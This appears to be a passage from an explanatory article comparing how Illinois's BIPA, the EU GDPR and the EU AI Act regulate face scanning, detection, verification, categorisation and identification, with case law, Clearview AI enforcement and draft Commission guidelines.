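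The August 2024 amendment reversed this for repeated scans by the same method, as Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains, so the employee's claim would fall to $1,000. It was unclear whether the amendment applied to suits already filed. District courts had all ruled that it did not, according to Smith Gambrell Russell's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). When the Seventh Circuit heard *Clay v. Union Pacific*, one judge remarked that billions of dollars seemed to depend on "how we label the change", as quoted in Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*. In April 2026 the court treated it as a change to damages, not to the standards of liability, and so applied it to pending cases. Illinois's own courts could still disagree, because a federal ruling on state law does not bind them.

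The amendment helps an employer with a time clock far more than a company that scans each person once, and it does little to limit what a company could owe a very large class. In June 2026 Rosenstengel certified the Apple suit as a class action, which allows a few plaintiffs to sue for everyone in the same position. The plaintiffs estimate that the class includes up to 6.5 million people. At $1,000 to $5,000 each, Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026) puts the total at $6.5 billion to $32.5 billion.

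Yew and Xiang (2022) point out in *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* that, with sums like these at stake, most companies settle before a court can rule on the technical questions. The table's figures for TikTok and Shutterfly come from their paper, those for Facebook and Instagram from 9to5Mac's *Judge greenlights multi-billion-dollar class action over Apple Photos’ face recognition*, and those for Google from Techlicious' *Apple Faces $32.5 Billion Lawsuit Photos Face Scans*.

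| Company | What the suit was about | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Suggesting names for faces in photographs | $650 million |
| Google | Grouping faces in Google Photos | $100 million |
| TikTok | Locating facial features for filters, and estimating demographic traits | $92 million |
| Instagram | Collecting and storing biometric data | $68.5 million |
| Shutterfly | Grouping similar faces | $6.75 million |

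Settlements were not consistently larger for more capable systems. Google and Shutterfly settled over the same function for very different sums, and TikTok paid more than either Instagram or Shutterfly over features that TikTok said could not identify anyone. The suit against TikTok also relied on other laws, so its settlement does not reflect BIPA claims alone. But BIPA sets the same damages for a scan used to position virtual lipstick as for one used to identify a stranger, and a company's total exposure depends mostly on how many people it has scanned.

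Clearview AI, which sells a search engine for faces, is the clearest example of identification among the companies sued. The Seventh Circuit threw out its settlement in July 2026, partly because it offered a nationwide class "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

### Redesigns, real and verbal

Some companies withhold products or features from Illinois. Yew and Xiang report that Google disabled a selfie feature in its Arts & Culture app there in 2018, that its Nest cameras do not offer familiar-face recognition there, and that Sony will not sell its robot dog Aibo there. Other companies ask for consent, which is fairly easy for a try-on tool because the person it scans is looking at the screen. A photo app can't easily do the same, because many of the faces it scans belong to people who have never opened it. Companies that make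 photo apps therefore have more reason to change what they store or how they describe it.

A fair test of such a change is whether the company, an employee or a thief can do less with the data. Deleting a face template at once passes this test if the company really does it, because nobody can steal or reuse deleted data. But the company can still identify people before it deletes the data. A shop camera could check every visitor against a watchlist, delete each template within a second, and still identify every visitor who is on the list.

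Keeping templates on the user's device also reduces the risk. A thief who breaks into one phone gets one person's album instead of a database of millions, and the manufacturer cannot search everybody's albums at once. But the app's developer could presumably release an update that copies the templates to its servers. That would remove the protection, and BIPA's duties would then apply.

The benefit of never linking a scan to a name is harder to judge because it depends on what the scan contains. If a tool records only a few points around the lips, a breach would expose little. If it stores a full face template without a name, anyone with the same software and a labelled photograph of the customer can identify them later. Omitting the name then mostly changes the scan's legal description, but under the reasoning in *Castelaz* that may be enough to get a suit dismissed.

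Calling a function "analysis" or "grouping" does not change the data. Apple told the court in 2025 that its People album does not "know" anyone's actual identity, according to MLex's *Apple says BIPA does not apply to People album feature* (2025), but the same is true of any template until somebody attaches a name to it. Arlo was sued despite using the name "Person Detection".

### Four gaps between the Act and the technology

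Yew and Xiang argue that BIPA and the people who build face-processing systems are at odds over control, identifiability, consent and purpose. Xiang works at Sony AI and Yew did part of the work there as an intern, so both have ties to one of the companies that avoid Illinois. Their paper dates from June 2022, so it can be checked against four years of later rulings.

They observed that engineers see on-device processing as a way to protect privacy, while Rosenstengel had ruled in Apple's case that a company can be in possession of data on a user's phone if the user has no control over it. The Seventh Circuit has since sided with the engineers. The complaint behind the earlier ruling remains, because Gallery's users say they still cannot turn the feature off.

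Yew and Xiang wrote that courts had not seriously considered whether a scan can identify anyone, and had treated facial landmarks, which may number only five or more than ninety, much like face templates. They suggested that landmarks for applying virtual make-up might deserve different treatment from the templates that unlock phones. Six months later, the first CVS ruling made identifiability decisive. But judges have mostly looked for a name instead of asking what kind of numbers the system produces. As a result, a make-up tool may fall under the Act if its user has typed in an email address, while face unlock stays outside it.

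They also give an example in which the law seems to hinder the privacy it is meant to protect. Researchers blurred the faces in ImageNet, a large collection of training images, after finding them with Amazon software that locates eyes, noses and mouths. If those locations are biometric identifiers, a company would need written consent from everyone whose face it wanted to hide. A judge who follows *Zellmer* would probably reject that result, because locating facial features does not identify anyone, but one who follows *Hunt* might have to accept it. In either case, the Act does not cover the unblurred photographs, even though acquaintances could recognise the people in them.

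Many researchers and Illinois legislators seem to disagree about consent more because of their values than because either side misunderstands the technology. IBM took a million face photographs from Flickr to build a more diverse dataset, and a court let people in the pictures sue IBM for not asking their permission. Many researchers think it acceptable to use pictures that are already public, but Illinois legislators decided otherwise.

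Finally, Yew and Xiang argue that BIPA ignores purpose. A face filter and a system that sorts users by demographic group for advertisers trigger the same duties if they use the same facial landmarks, although people feel very differently about them. This is largely right, but the Act's exemptions make some purposes matter. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit revived a suit over an eyewear company's try-on tool because it needed more evidence on whether a health care exemption applied, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*. A month later it ruled that Nuance, which supplied voice identification to a financial planning firm, was exempt, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). The eyewear company still has to defend itself, even though its tool, unlike Nuance's, has no need to identify anyone.

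## The GDPR: the same photograph, regulated by what is done with it

Illinois judges have disagreed about whether the law covers a face scan only when a company uses it to identify someone, or as soon as the company could do so. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses both tests. Data counts as biometric when it makes identification possible, and the strictest rules apply when it is processed to identify someone.

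The GDPR has applied since 2018. It covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, which means information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police forces and defines biometric data in the same words.

### Two steps from a photograph to an identification

A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data even if nobody analyses it. Whoever keeps it needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not override. They must also explain what they are doing and answer requests to see or delete the picture.

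The first step towards stricter rules is Article 4(14), which defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of someone's bodily or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. Recital 51, part of the explanatory preamble, adds that photographs qualify only when somebody processes them by a technical method that allows unique identification or authentication. No European law explains what "specific technical processing" means. *Mapping the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe* (Christakis, Bannelier and colleagues, 2022) concludes from regulators' statements that it means computing a face template that could be used for matching.

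The second step is Article 9(1), which prohibits the processing of especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The prohibition covers biometric data only when an organisation processes it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. The organisation must then meet one of the exceptions in Article 9(2), such as the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

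Suppose that a shop's camera takes a picture of a customer.

| What the shop does with the picture | Status | What the shop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stores it | Personal data | A legal basis |
| Estimates the customer's age, without a template | Personal data | A legal basis |
| Makes a template and never matches it | Biometric data | A legal basis |
| Compares the template with that of the cardholder at the till | Biometric data used to identify | A legal basis and an Article 9 exception |
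| Compares the template with a watchlist of shoplifters | Biometric data used to identify | A legal basis and an Article 9 exception |

The third row follows the reading of Christakis and colleagues, under which the law oddly defines a category of data and then attaches no extra duty to it. They also find the definition confusing because it gives "facial images" as an example of biometric data, although most facial images do not meet the rest of the definition. A raw photograph also usually contains more information about a person than the template made from it.

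Member states added the words "specific technical processing" late, in June 2015, when they agreed their common position on the law. Christakis and colleagues suggest that governments may have wanted to keep police photograph collections outside the special rules. The legal scholar Els Kindt objects that biometric identification requires such a collection to exist first, and that building one already puts people's rights at risk.

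### A returning customer and a hotel guest

The European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national regulators agree on how to read the GDPR, addressed the case in the third row in its *Guidelines 3/2019* on video devices. The guidelines set three criteria for Article 9: the data must concern a person's characteristics, result from specific technical processing, and serve the purpose of unique identification.

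One of the Board's examples is a shop that chooses advertisements by the customer's apparent age and gender. If the system makes no templates for identifying people, Article 9 does not apply. But if the shop stores templates to recognise the same customer at another screen, Article 9 applies from the start, even if the shop never learns the customer's name. Recognising a customer without knowing their name is the middle row of the Future of Privacy Forum's scale, and the Board groups it with identification. In the CVS case in Illinois, by contrast, the typed-in name was decisive.

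Another example resembles Zellmer's case against Facebook. A hotel wants its cameras to alert the manager when a VIP arrives, and the VIPs have agreed to this. To find them, the software must make a template of every guest who walks in. The Board considers that the hotel needs an Article 9 exception for the other guests as well, because the purpose of the system is to identify people. Under this approach, it would not have mattered that Facebook had no template of Zellmer.

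The European approach avoids the hardest question in *Zellmer*, which was what a list of numbers could reveal in principle. A regulator only has to establish what the operator is trying to do, and there is little doubt about that when a system searches for VIPs. But the hotel must get consent from strangers or give up the system, a burden that the trial judge in Zellmer's case thought unreasonable.

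### Smart cameras and the mask counters

The French regulator, CNIL, wrote in a 2019 opinion on face recognition that "smart" cameras that merely detect faces are not face recognition systems. According to Christakis and colleagues, it also called software that spots violent incidents or reads emotions "not typically biometric", though it thought such software raised serious ethical questions.

The Board's *Guidelines 05/2022*, on police use of face recognition, are slightly more cautious. They accept that tools that read emotions or detect abnormal behaviour may fall outside the special rules, as long as the aim is not to identify anyone. They also warn that an operator can combine such a tool with another system that identifies people.

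During the Covid-19 pandemic, CNIL considered software from Datakalab, a French start-up, that counted how many people were wearing masks. The customers, the Paris public transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes, wanted statistics to guide their prevention work and did not plan to punish anybody. CNIL accepted that the system was "not intended, nor technically capable, of identifying individuals", because it did not generate a template.

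CNIL considered both purpose and capability. Its capability finding was easier to make than the one about Facebook's face signatures, because Datakalab's software produced no list of numbers to assess. An inspector can check whether a program creates a template much more easily than whether a template is good enough to identify someone.

Datakalab still had to comply with the rest of the GDPR. The cameras filmed recognisable people, so CNIL treated the system as processing personal data and required a legal basis under Article 6. In a 2022 consultation on similar cameras, CNIL said this holds even if the operator anonymises or destroys the images very quickly. The Ninth Circuit left the equivalent question open in Zellmer's case.

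The right to object caused more trouble than the legal basis. CNIL pointed out in June 2020 that people who walk past a smart camera often have no practical way to object. In March 2021 the French government issued a decree that allowed mask counting on public transport and removed the right to object to it. So even a system that could not identify anyone needed a change in the law before operators could use it with confidence.

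### Age, gender and mood

Critics think a test based on unique identification leaves too much out. Christakis and colleagues describe face analysis as including not only guessing age and gender but also reading people's moods and looking for signs that they are lying, as the iBorderCtrl project tried to do in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. None of this requires a template. A person wrongly marked as a liar can suffer for it whether or not the software identifies them.

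In 2022 two members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed adding a category called "biometrics-based data" to the draft EU AI Act. It would have covered signals such as facial expressions, gait and pulse, whether or not they could identify anyone. France, which was chairing the member states' negotiations, instead proposed deleting the identification requirement from the definition of biometric data. Christakis and colleagues doubted that two European laws could define the same term differently, but the AI Act now has the wider definition and the GDPR keeps the old one.

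One reply to the critics is that Article 9 also covers data about ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, however an organisation obtains it. Software that sorts faces by ethnic origin therefore falls under the strict rules even if it identifies no one. The gap mainly concerns software that sorts faces by age, gender or emotion.

Another reply is that the ordinary duties still apply there, and Datakalab shows that they have some force. But they are weaker, because a shop that wants to guess its customers' mood can argue that it has a legitimate interest, while one that wants to identify them will normally need their explicit consent. The shop makes the first assessment of its legitimate interest itself, and a regulator may never look at it if nobody complains.

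Even so, a classification mistake matters less in Europe than in Illinois, because the GDPR imposes minimum duties on every operator. If a regulator decides that a system falls outside Article 9's stricter rules, the operator still needs a legal basis and must still give people an explanation. BIPA imposes no duties if a court decides that a face scan is not a biometric identifier.

### Clearview AI

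The American company Clearview AI moved photographs from the first row of the table to the last. It copied pictures of faces from websites and social media, where most were ordinary personal data, and made templates from them. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages where it found them. In 2024, the Dutch regulator said the collection held more than 30 billion photographs.

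The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. In May 2022 its Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. The Commissioner objected to more than identification. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the company also monitors people's behaviour and offers this as a commercial service.

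Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The French regulator found that Clearview had breached ordinary duties under the GDPR by collecting the photographs without a legal basis and by not properly answering people who asked to see or delete their data.

These fines seem to have changed little. In 2023 CNIL demanded another €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it was complying with the first decision. The Dutch regulator complained that earlier penalties had not changed the company's conduct, and said it was investigating whether it could hold the directors personally responsible. Clearview has no office in the EU, and a regulator cannot easily collect money from a company with no staff or property within its reach.

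The British case has gone on for more than four years without a decision on whether the fine was justified. The law applies to a company abroad if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, a tribunal found in October 2023 that Clearview met this condition but that its activities fell outside the law's subject matter. Clearview's customers were foreign state bodies, and the GDPR does not regulate what foreign states do in policing or national security.

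The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. It separated Clearview's own processing from that of its customers and interpreted monitoring broadly, according to Slaughter and May's *London calling*. The decision settled only jurisdiction, and Clifford Chance's *ICO v Clearview AI* (2025) explains that the rest of Clearview's appeal goes back to the lower tribunal.

Clearview then took the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case over three days in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three issues: whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether work for foreign states takes that processing outside the law. Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator, argues that only states can claim state immunity,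 and that Clearview must lose the whole appeal if the court finds that the company does its own monitoring.

Clearview denies that it monitors anyone and warns that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). The warning may be credible, because a photograph of a face does not show where the person lives, so Clearview might have to delete far more than UK residents' pictures to be sure of complying.

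Searching for people by their faces is about as clear a case of identification as there could be under the GDPR. The courts have instead dealt with who falls under the law and where, and a better definition of biometric data would not have shortened those disputes. Making Clearview pay has also been difficult in the United States. *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that when the Seventh Circuit threw out the company's settlement in July 2026, the judges thought the deal served largely to give the lawyers a chance at a large payment later.

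Regulators have found it easier to act against Clearview's customers. Sweden's regulator fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using the service. The Board's *Guidelines 05/2022* called for a ban on police searches of databases built by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. European police forces have good reason to obey, because regulators can reach them and collect fines. But these measures don't protect Europeans when police outside Europe search for their faces.

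### A separate rule for verification

The GDPR groups the last two rows of the table together, although checking one cardholder is much less intrusive than searching a watchlist. This affected two high schools in the south of France that tried face verification at their gates in 2019. Each pupil's badge was linked to one image in a database, and the software checked whether the face at the gate matched it. CNIL stopped the project because the pupils had not freely consented and because the processing was neither necessary nor proportionate. The president of the region accused CNIL of being "lost in the previous century", but a court in Marseille agreed with CNIL.

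The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would treat verification separately from identification. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* describes a new exemption from Article 9 for verification. A May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, keeps one-to-many identification outside the exemption.

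Under that draft, an organisation could verify faces without explicit consent if this was necessary for its purpose and no method that was less intrusive worked as well. The template, or the means of using it, would also have to be under the person's "sole control", meaning that the person decided when and how the organisation used the data and the organisation had no technical means of reading it in decrypted form. A template that stayed on the person's phone would meet this condition, as would an encrypted template on a company's server if only the person held the key.

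"Sole control" adds a capability test to a law that otherwise depends mostly on purpose. A company's promise not to look at the templates would not be enough, and somebody would have to check that the encryption prevents the company from looking. The Council's draft treats encryption more favorably than Rosenstengel's ruling on Apple's Photos app, but it would not help such an app, because grouping faces does not confirm a claimed identity. The French schools would probably fail too, since they relied on a central database and could have checked the badges by hand.

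In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported using biometric data for verification, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. France, however, warned that "any data controller could introduce biometric procedures simply because the technology is available", as quoted in Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026). The draft's conditions partly address this concern, but one response in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) cites the requirements added to the biometric exemption as one reason to doubt that the package still simplifies anything.

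The Omnibus would also create an exemption for AI developers whose training data contains sensitive information by accident. The Council of the EU's draft denies this exemption to anyone who needs the sensitive data for their purpose, so a company that builds templates to train a face matcher presumably could not use it.

None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. Two weeks earlier, camps in the Parliament still disagreed widely, according to Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

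## The EU AI Act's separate rules for verifying, categorising and identifying people

The GDPR applies the same strict rules whether a shop checks one cardholder's face or searches a watchlist. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats these as different activities. It places duties on providers (the companies that make AI systems) and deployers (the organisations that use them). The GDPR applies alongside it, so the operator of a face scanner that falls outside the AI Act's stricter rules still needs a legal basis for processing the data.

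The AI Act bans some practices and sets a lower tier of high-risk systems, which includes most systems intended for a use listed in the Act's Annex III. Their providers' duties include managing risks, checking the quality of training data, keeping technical documentation and making human oversight possible. The most detailed guide to which systems are high-risk is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. It contains dozens of examples, some of which are hard to reconcile with one another.

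### Five functions and their duties

The table combines Annex III with the bans in Article 5(1)(f) to (h).

| Function | Outside the high-risk class | High-risk | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting that someone is there | Counting train passengers with infrared cameras | Spotting people who cross a border at an unauthorised place | – |
| Verification | Unlocking a phone | – | – |
| Categorisation | Estimating age or gender | Inferring ethnic origin or health | Inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation |
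| Emotion recognition | – | Judging a caller's mood from their voice | Use at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Identification | Checking faces at a stadium entrance | Searching recorded footage for a burglar | Police use in real time in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions |

On the Future of Privacy Forum's scale, duties rise as it becomes easier to name someone, whereas the EU AI Act sets separate levels for each function. Verification appears only in the first column. Emotion recognition has no entry there, although it need not identify anyone. Annex III (Springlex, *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*) exempts systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Legislators reasoned that such checks have a minor effect on people's rights compared with systems that can scan crowds without the involvement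 of the people being scanned.

The first row shows how far the Act departs from tiering by capability alone. An infrared camera that can detect only that a human is present is not classed as high-risk when it is used to prevent accidents on a railway line, but a similar camera used to catch people crossing a border falls under Annex III's heading for migration.

The bans on emotion recognition and categorisation cover both selling and using a system, but the ban on real-time identification covers only use, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur. A company may therefore still sell such a system to the police. The police may use it to find missing people and victims of three serious crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious cases.

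### Biometric data that identifies nobody

*Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines biometric data almost as the GDPR does, but it does not require that the data allow or confirm someone's unique identification.

The Commission explains that the Act is also meant to cover systems that use bodily data for purposes other than identification. Software that detects anger in callers' voices might rely on pitch and volume, which could be too crude to tell one caller from another. Under the GDPR's definition, that software might not process biometric data, so it would fall outside the Act's rules on emotion recognition, which apply only to inferences from biometric data. The Act's wider definition has much the same effect as the separate category that Benifei and Tudorache had proposed.

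Czarnocki, Jasserand and Kindt point out in *AI Acts' Ripple Effect on Biometric Data* that the GDPR's definition of biometric data already seems narrower than the one in international technical standards.

A wider definition of biometric data still has limits. Inferring somebody's mood from how they type uses biometric data, but inferring it from the words they typed does not. Following a suspect through a station by their red scarf does not use biometric data either.

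The Act's definition of biometric data also matters less than its counterpart in Illinois, because a system can process biometric data and still fall outside the high-risk class. Classification depends mostly on the purpose of the processing, which is probably why legislators could accept such a broad definition.

### When identification is remote

The Act defines a remote biometric identification system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify people, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The definition includes the phrase "typically at a distance", so distance is usual but not required.

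The word "remote" was dropped from an earlier draft because governments found it confusing. Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* reports that they restored it when they realised the law would otherwise cover fingerprints.

The Commission illustrates the condition about purpose with a border gate. The gate photographs a traveller and compares the face with the picture in the passport's chip, which is verification. If it also compares the face with a criminal database, such as one held by Interpol, the Commission considers it remote identification. The gate then falls into the high-risk class, even though the camera and matching software can be the same in both cases.

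This result is hard to reconcile with the Commission's reading of active involvement. On that reading, people have to take part, for example by consciously facing a sensor, and putting up a notice is not enough. Passengers who walk up to a reader and use their face as a metro ticket take part, unlike passengers filmed by ceiling cameras. A traveller at a border gate also walks up and faces a sensor, and so seems to be actively involved too.

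In another of the Commission's examples, police fence off a city square for a public event and check everyone who enters against a watchlist of terrorism suspects. Visitors have to stand in a marked zone and look at the scanner, so the Commission counts them as actively involved. The traveller and the visitor both knowingly present their faces to software that searches a list of suspects, yet only the border gate counts as remote identification.

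Perhaps the difference is that organisers tell visitors about the check in advance, while a traveller may think the gate only checks the passport. The Commission does not offer this explanation, and it would fit badly with another of its examples, in which police photograph a suspect after an arrest and search a database for the face. The Commission considers this suspect actively involved too, though the suspect presumably has little choice.

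### Stadium gates and smart corridors

The European Commission's web page *Biometrics*, which gives the draft's examples, includes two about stadiums. In the first, which is remote identification, cameras on the walls and ceiling record the crowd, and after an incident somebody compares the faces with a database to find the offenders. In the second, a camera at the entrance is used to check for fans on a blacklist. This is not remote identification, because people have to step in front of the camera to get in.

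Both systems compare one face with many. Suppose 50,000 people attend a match, the blacklist has 1,000 names, and the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million. The entrance camera makes 50 million comparisons and stops about 50 innocent fans. A person who looks into the camera gives the software a better picture, which should reduce the error rate but not the number of comparisons.

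The Commission reads active involvement even more broadly for the "smart corridor". People who have registered for an event walk through a short passage without stopping while cameras capture their faces from several angles. Security staff approach and turn away anyone the system does not recognise. The Commission keeps this system outside the high-risk class because the registered visitors actively participate.

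But the corridor also has to scan people who never registered, to check whether they are in the database. The European Data Protection Board considered such bystanders in its example of the hotel and its VIPs, but the Commission considers only the people the corridor is meant to recognise. This is defensible, because unregistered visitors stay anonymous and learn only that they are not on the list. The defence doesn't work for the stadium blacklist, because the only people that system recognises are those who don't want to be recognised.

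The Commission also stretches the idea of verification. Article 3(36) defines it as a one-to-one comparison, but the Commission's example of exempt verification is a camera at a power plant's entrance that compares each face with a database of everybody allowed inside. The Commission itself labels this comparison "one-to-many". In practice, the draft's distinction depends more on whether people cooperate than on whether the comparison is one-to-one or one-to-many.

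### Sorting the faces in a case file

The third condition is a reference database, which can contain the data of a single person. Police might collect all the footage from around a crime scene and use software to group the appearances of each face, to work out who was where. The Commission does not class this as high-risk, because the police use only material linked to the scene and do not match anyone against outside records.

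If officers instead take one suspect's picture and search the same footage for it, the Commission says that this picture could count as a reference database, which makes the search remote identification. The technical difference points the other way. Searching 1,000 face images for one suspect takes 1,000 comparisons. Grouping them by comparing each image with every other takes

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

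comparisons, and it traces the movements of everyone in the footage at once. As in Samsung's Gallery app, one name is then enough to label a whole group.

The draft is also unclear about whether linking crimes through biometric data counts as identification. In one passage, the Commission says that using biometric samples to find links between criminal cases is not identification. In another, its example of "initial identification" is police comparing a burglar's face with biometric traces from other crime scenes to see whether the same person was involved.

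That term determines whether the police need permission. They need no specific authorisation for an initial identification, which means finding out who an unknown person is. Once they have a suspect and want to know where that person went, Article 26(10) requires authorisation from a judge or from an administrative body whose decisions are binding and open to court review. They must request it within 48 hours of starting. The Future of Privacy Forum ranked naming a stranger above following someone around. This rule reverses that order, presumably because police who track a suspect are often about to make an arrest.

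In both kinds of search, police may not run face recognition on everybody in a weekend's city-centre footage in the hope of finding offenders, or make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match.

Facebook's Tag Suggestions would probably have met all three conditions. Its purpose was to suggest names, it compared faces with stored templates, and people like Clayton Zellmer did nothing to take part. The Commission's examples of remote identification include software that searches broadcasters' archives for public figures. A European regulator would therefore not need to ask whether Zellmer's face signature could identify him. But the high-risk rules mainly concern product safety and would not have required Facebook to ask for his consent.

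### Which traits are sensitive

Software that estimates a person's age categorises them under the Act. The preamble (DATUREX, *Recital 16*) lists sex, age, hair colour and tattoos among the possible categories. But Annex III covers only traits that the GDPR treats as sensitive, and Article 5 bans inferring several of these, which leaves Annex III with mainly ethnic origin, genetic data and health. The Commission gives as examples software that sorts patients by stage of disease from the way they walk, and airport cameras that infer passengers' ethnic origin.

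Regulators may struggle to tell the airport cameras from a banned system that infers race. A model trained to predict ethnic origin from faces would probably predict race fairly well too, and its provider has an obvious reason to say it predicts ethnic origin.

Systems that classify people by age or gender face fewer restrictions, because the GDPR does not list either trait as sensitive. For example, a system is not high-risk if it guesses an online shopper's gender from their typing to choose advertisements, or estimates a customer's age before a vending machine sells them cigarettes. Cameras at the EU's border may also estimate the age and gender of foreigners, but the system could be high-risk under the heading for migration if border authorities use those estimates to assess the risk that somebody poses.

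This treatment is convenient for age checks that keep children off gambling sites, but less convincing for gender. The Commission leaves gender out because a list in the GDPR does not include it, but that reason does not address the risk of discrimination shown on the Future of Privacy Forum's chart.

The draft also touches on combined traits, which the Illinois test for identifiers handles badly. In one example, witnesses describe a suspect as a skinny woman in her mid-thirties, 160 to 165 cm tall, with light skin, dark hair and brown eyes, and police use software to flag everyone in the footage who fits. The Commission calls this categorisation because the software makes no template that would allow identification, even though the description might fit only one woman among a few hundred faces.

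Elsewhere the Commission accepts that a combination of face, height, build, hair colour, eye colour and gait can uniquely identify a person, and it treats a system that matches such combinations against stored templates as biometric identification. It does not say how many traits a description needs before it counts as identification. Simply sorting people by hair or eye colour is not banned, and DATUREX's *Recital 30* mentions police work as a possible use.

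### Reading emotions, even badly

Emotion recognition means inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* explains that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans allow call centres to use it on customers. The 2026 draft classes such systems as high-risk, along with smart watches that report the wearer's mood only to the wearer and police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture". Pain and tiredness count as physical states, so detecting that a driver is sleepy is not emotion recognition. Neither is counting how often a broadcaster's newsreaders smile, provided the tool does not infer how they feel.

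The Commission doubts that emotion recognition works well, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person is not consistent. A capability threshold would miss software that cannot distinguish anger from concentration, but such software can still hurt someone if a police officer believes its output. The Act's definition includes it because the definition depends on the system's purpose, whether or not the system succeeds. This is a strong argument for regulating by purpose, and it applies to any AI product that people trust more than they should.

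### Closing the obvious escape routes

A provider could try to avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, such as separate modules for detecting faces, making templates and comparing them. The Commission treats several systems, including AI agents that act together, as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Freshfields, a law firm, reads the remaining exception as limited to components that are truly separable, do only procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

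Under the Commission's approach, a face signature would matter only as a step towards the suggested name. The Ninth Circuit did nearly the opposite when it judged one stage of Tag Suggestions on its own.

Providers may also try to avoid the rules by presenting categorisation as a minor feature of another service. Article 3(40) excludes categorisation that is "ancillary" to another commercial service, but only if it is strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. The feature must be unusable without the main service, and a provider may not add it to evade the Act. Recital 16 gives the example of social network filters that categorise facial features so that users can alter their pictures. A virtual lipstick tool would rarely need the exception, because finding someone's lips reveals nothing that the GDPR treats as sensitive, though the same tool can lead to a class action in Illinois.

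Providers also cannot avoid the rules by renaming a system's output. Software sold to detect an "angry attitude" is still emotion recognition, because the Commission does not distinguish attitudes from emotions. Police who add a short delay to a live search are still searching in real time under Article 3(42). A provider also cannot avoid the rules by describing a narrower purpose in the manual than in its advertisements, because under the definitions as reproduced by the Commission, promotional and sales materials are evidence of a system's intended purpose.

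National authorities can examine how a provider classified its system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules. An honest mistake therefore seems to lead only to correction, which gives providers a reason to keep a plausible explanation on file.

### The provider classifies its own system

All these safeguards start from a judgement that the provider makes about its own product. Even a system intended for a use in Annex III can leave the high-risk class under Article 6(3), if it meets one of four conditions listed by activeMind.legal, a law firm:

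- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly, but says there is no separate test of whether the system is in fact dangerous. A provider that meets one condition is exempt from all the high-risk duties. It must still record its reasoning before releasing the system, show this to an authority on request, and enter the system in an EU database.

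This filter probably matters less for biometrics than for most other areas, because any system that profiles people cannot use it. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal aspects, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. Software that reads emotions or sorts patients by illness does this almost by definition. It is less clear whether face identification counts as profiling, since matching a face to a name need not involve evaluating the person.

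Self-assessment has practical advantages. Authorities could not inspect every system before its release, and a public register at least helps them find systems to check. The assessment is also written before any dispute begins, whereas the main evidence in Zellmer's case was a declaration Meta prepared for the lawsuit. But authorities will not discover that an assessment is wrong unless they ask to see it.

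The Act's reliance on stated purpose creates a larger gap. If a system's intended purpose does not include a use in Annex III, the system cannot be high-risk under that list, whatever it is able to do. If a company sells face-matching software for sorting family photographs and a security firm uses it to search for people in a crowd, the security firm becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original company normally has to supply documents and technical access, under rules rewritten in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). One sentence in the manual could remove even this duty, if it clearly specifies that customers must not turn the software into a high-risk system.

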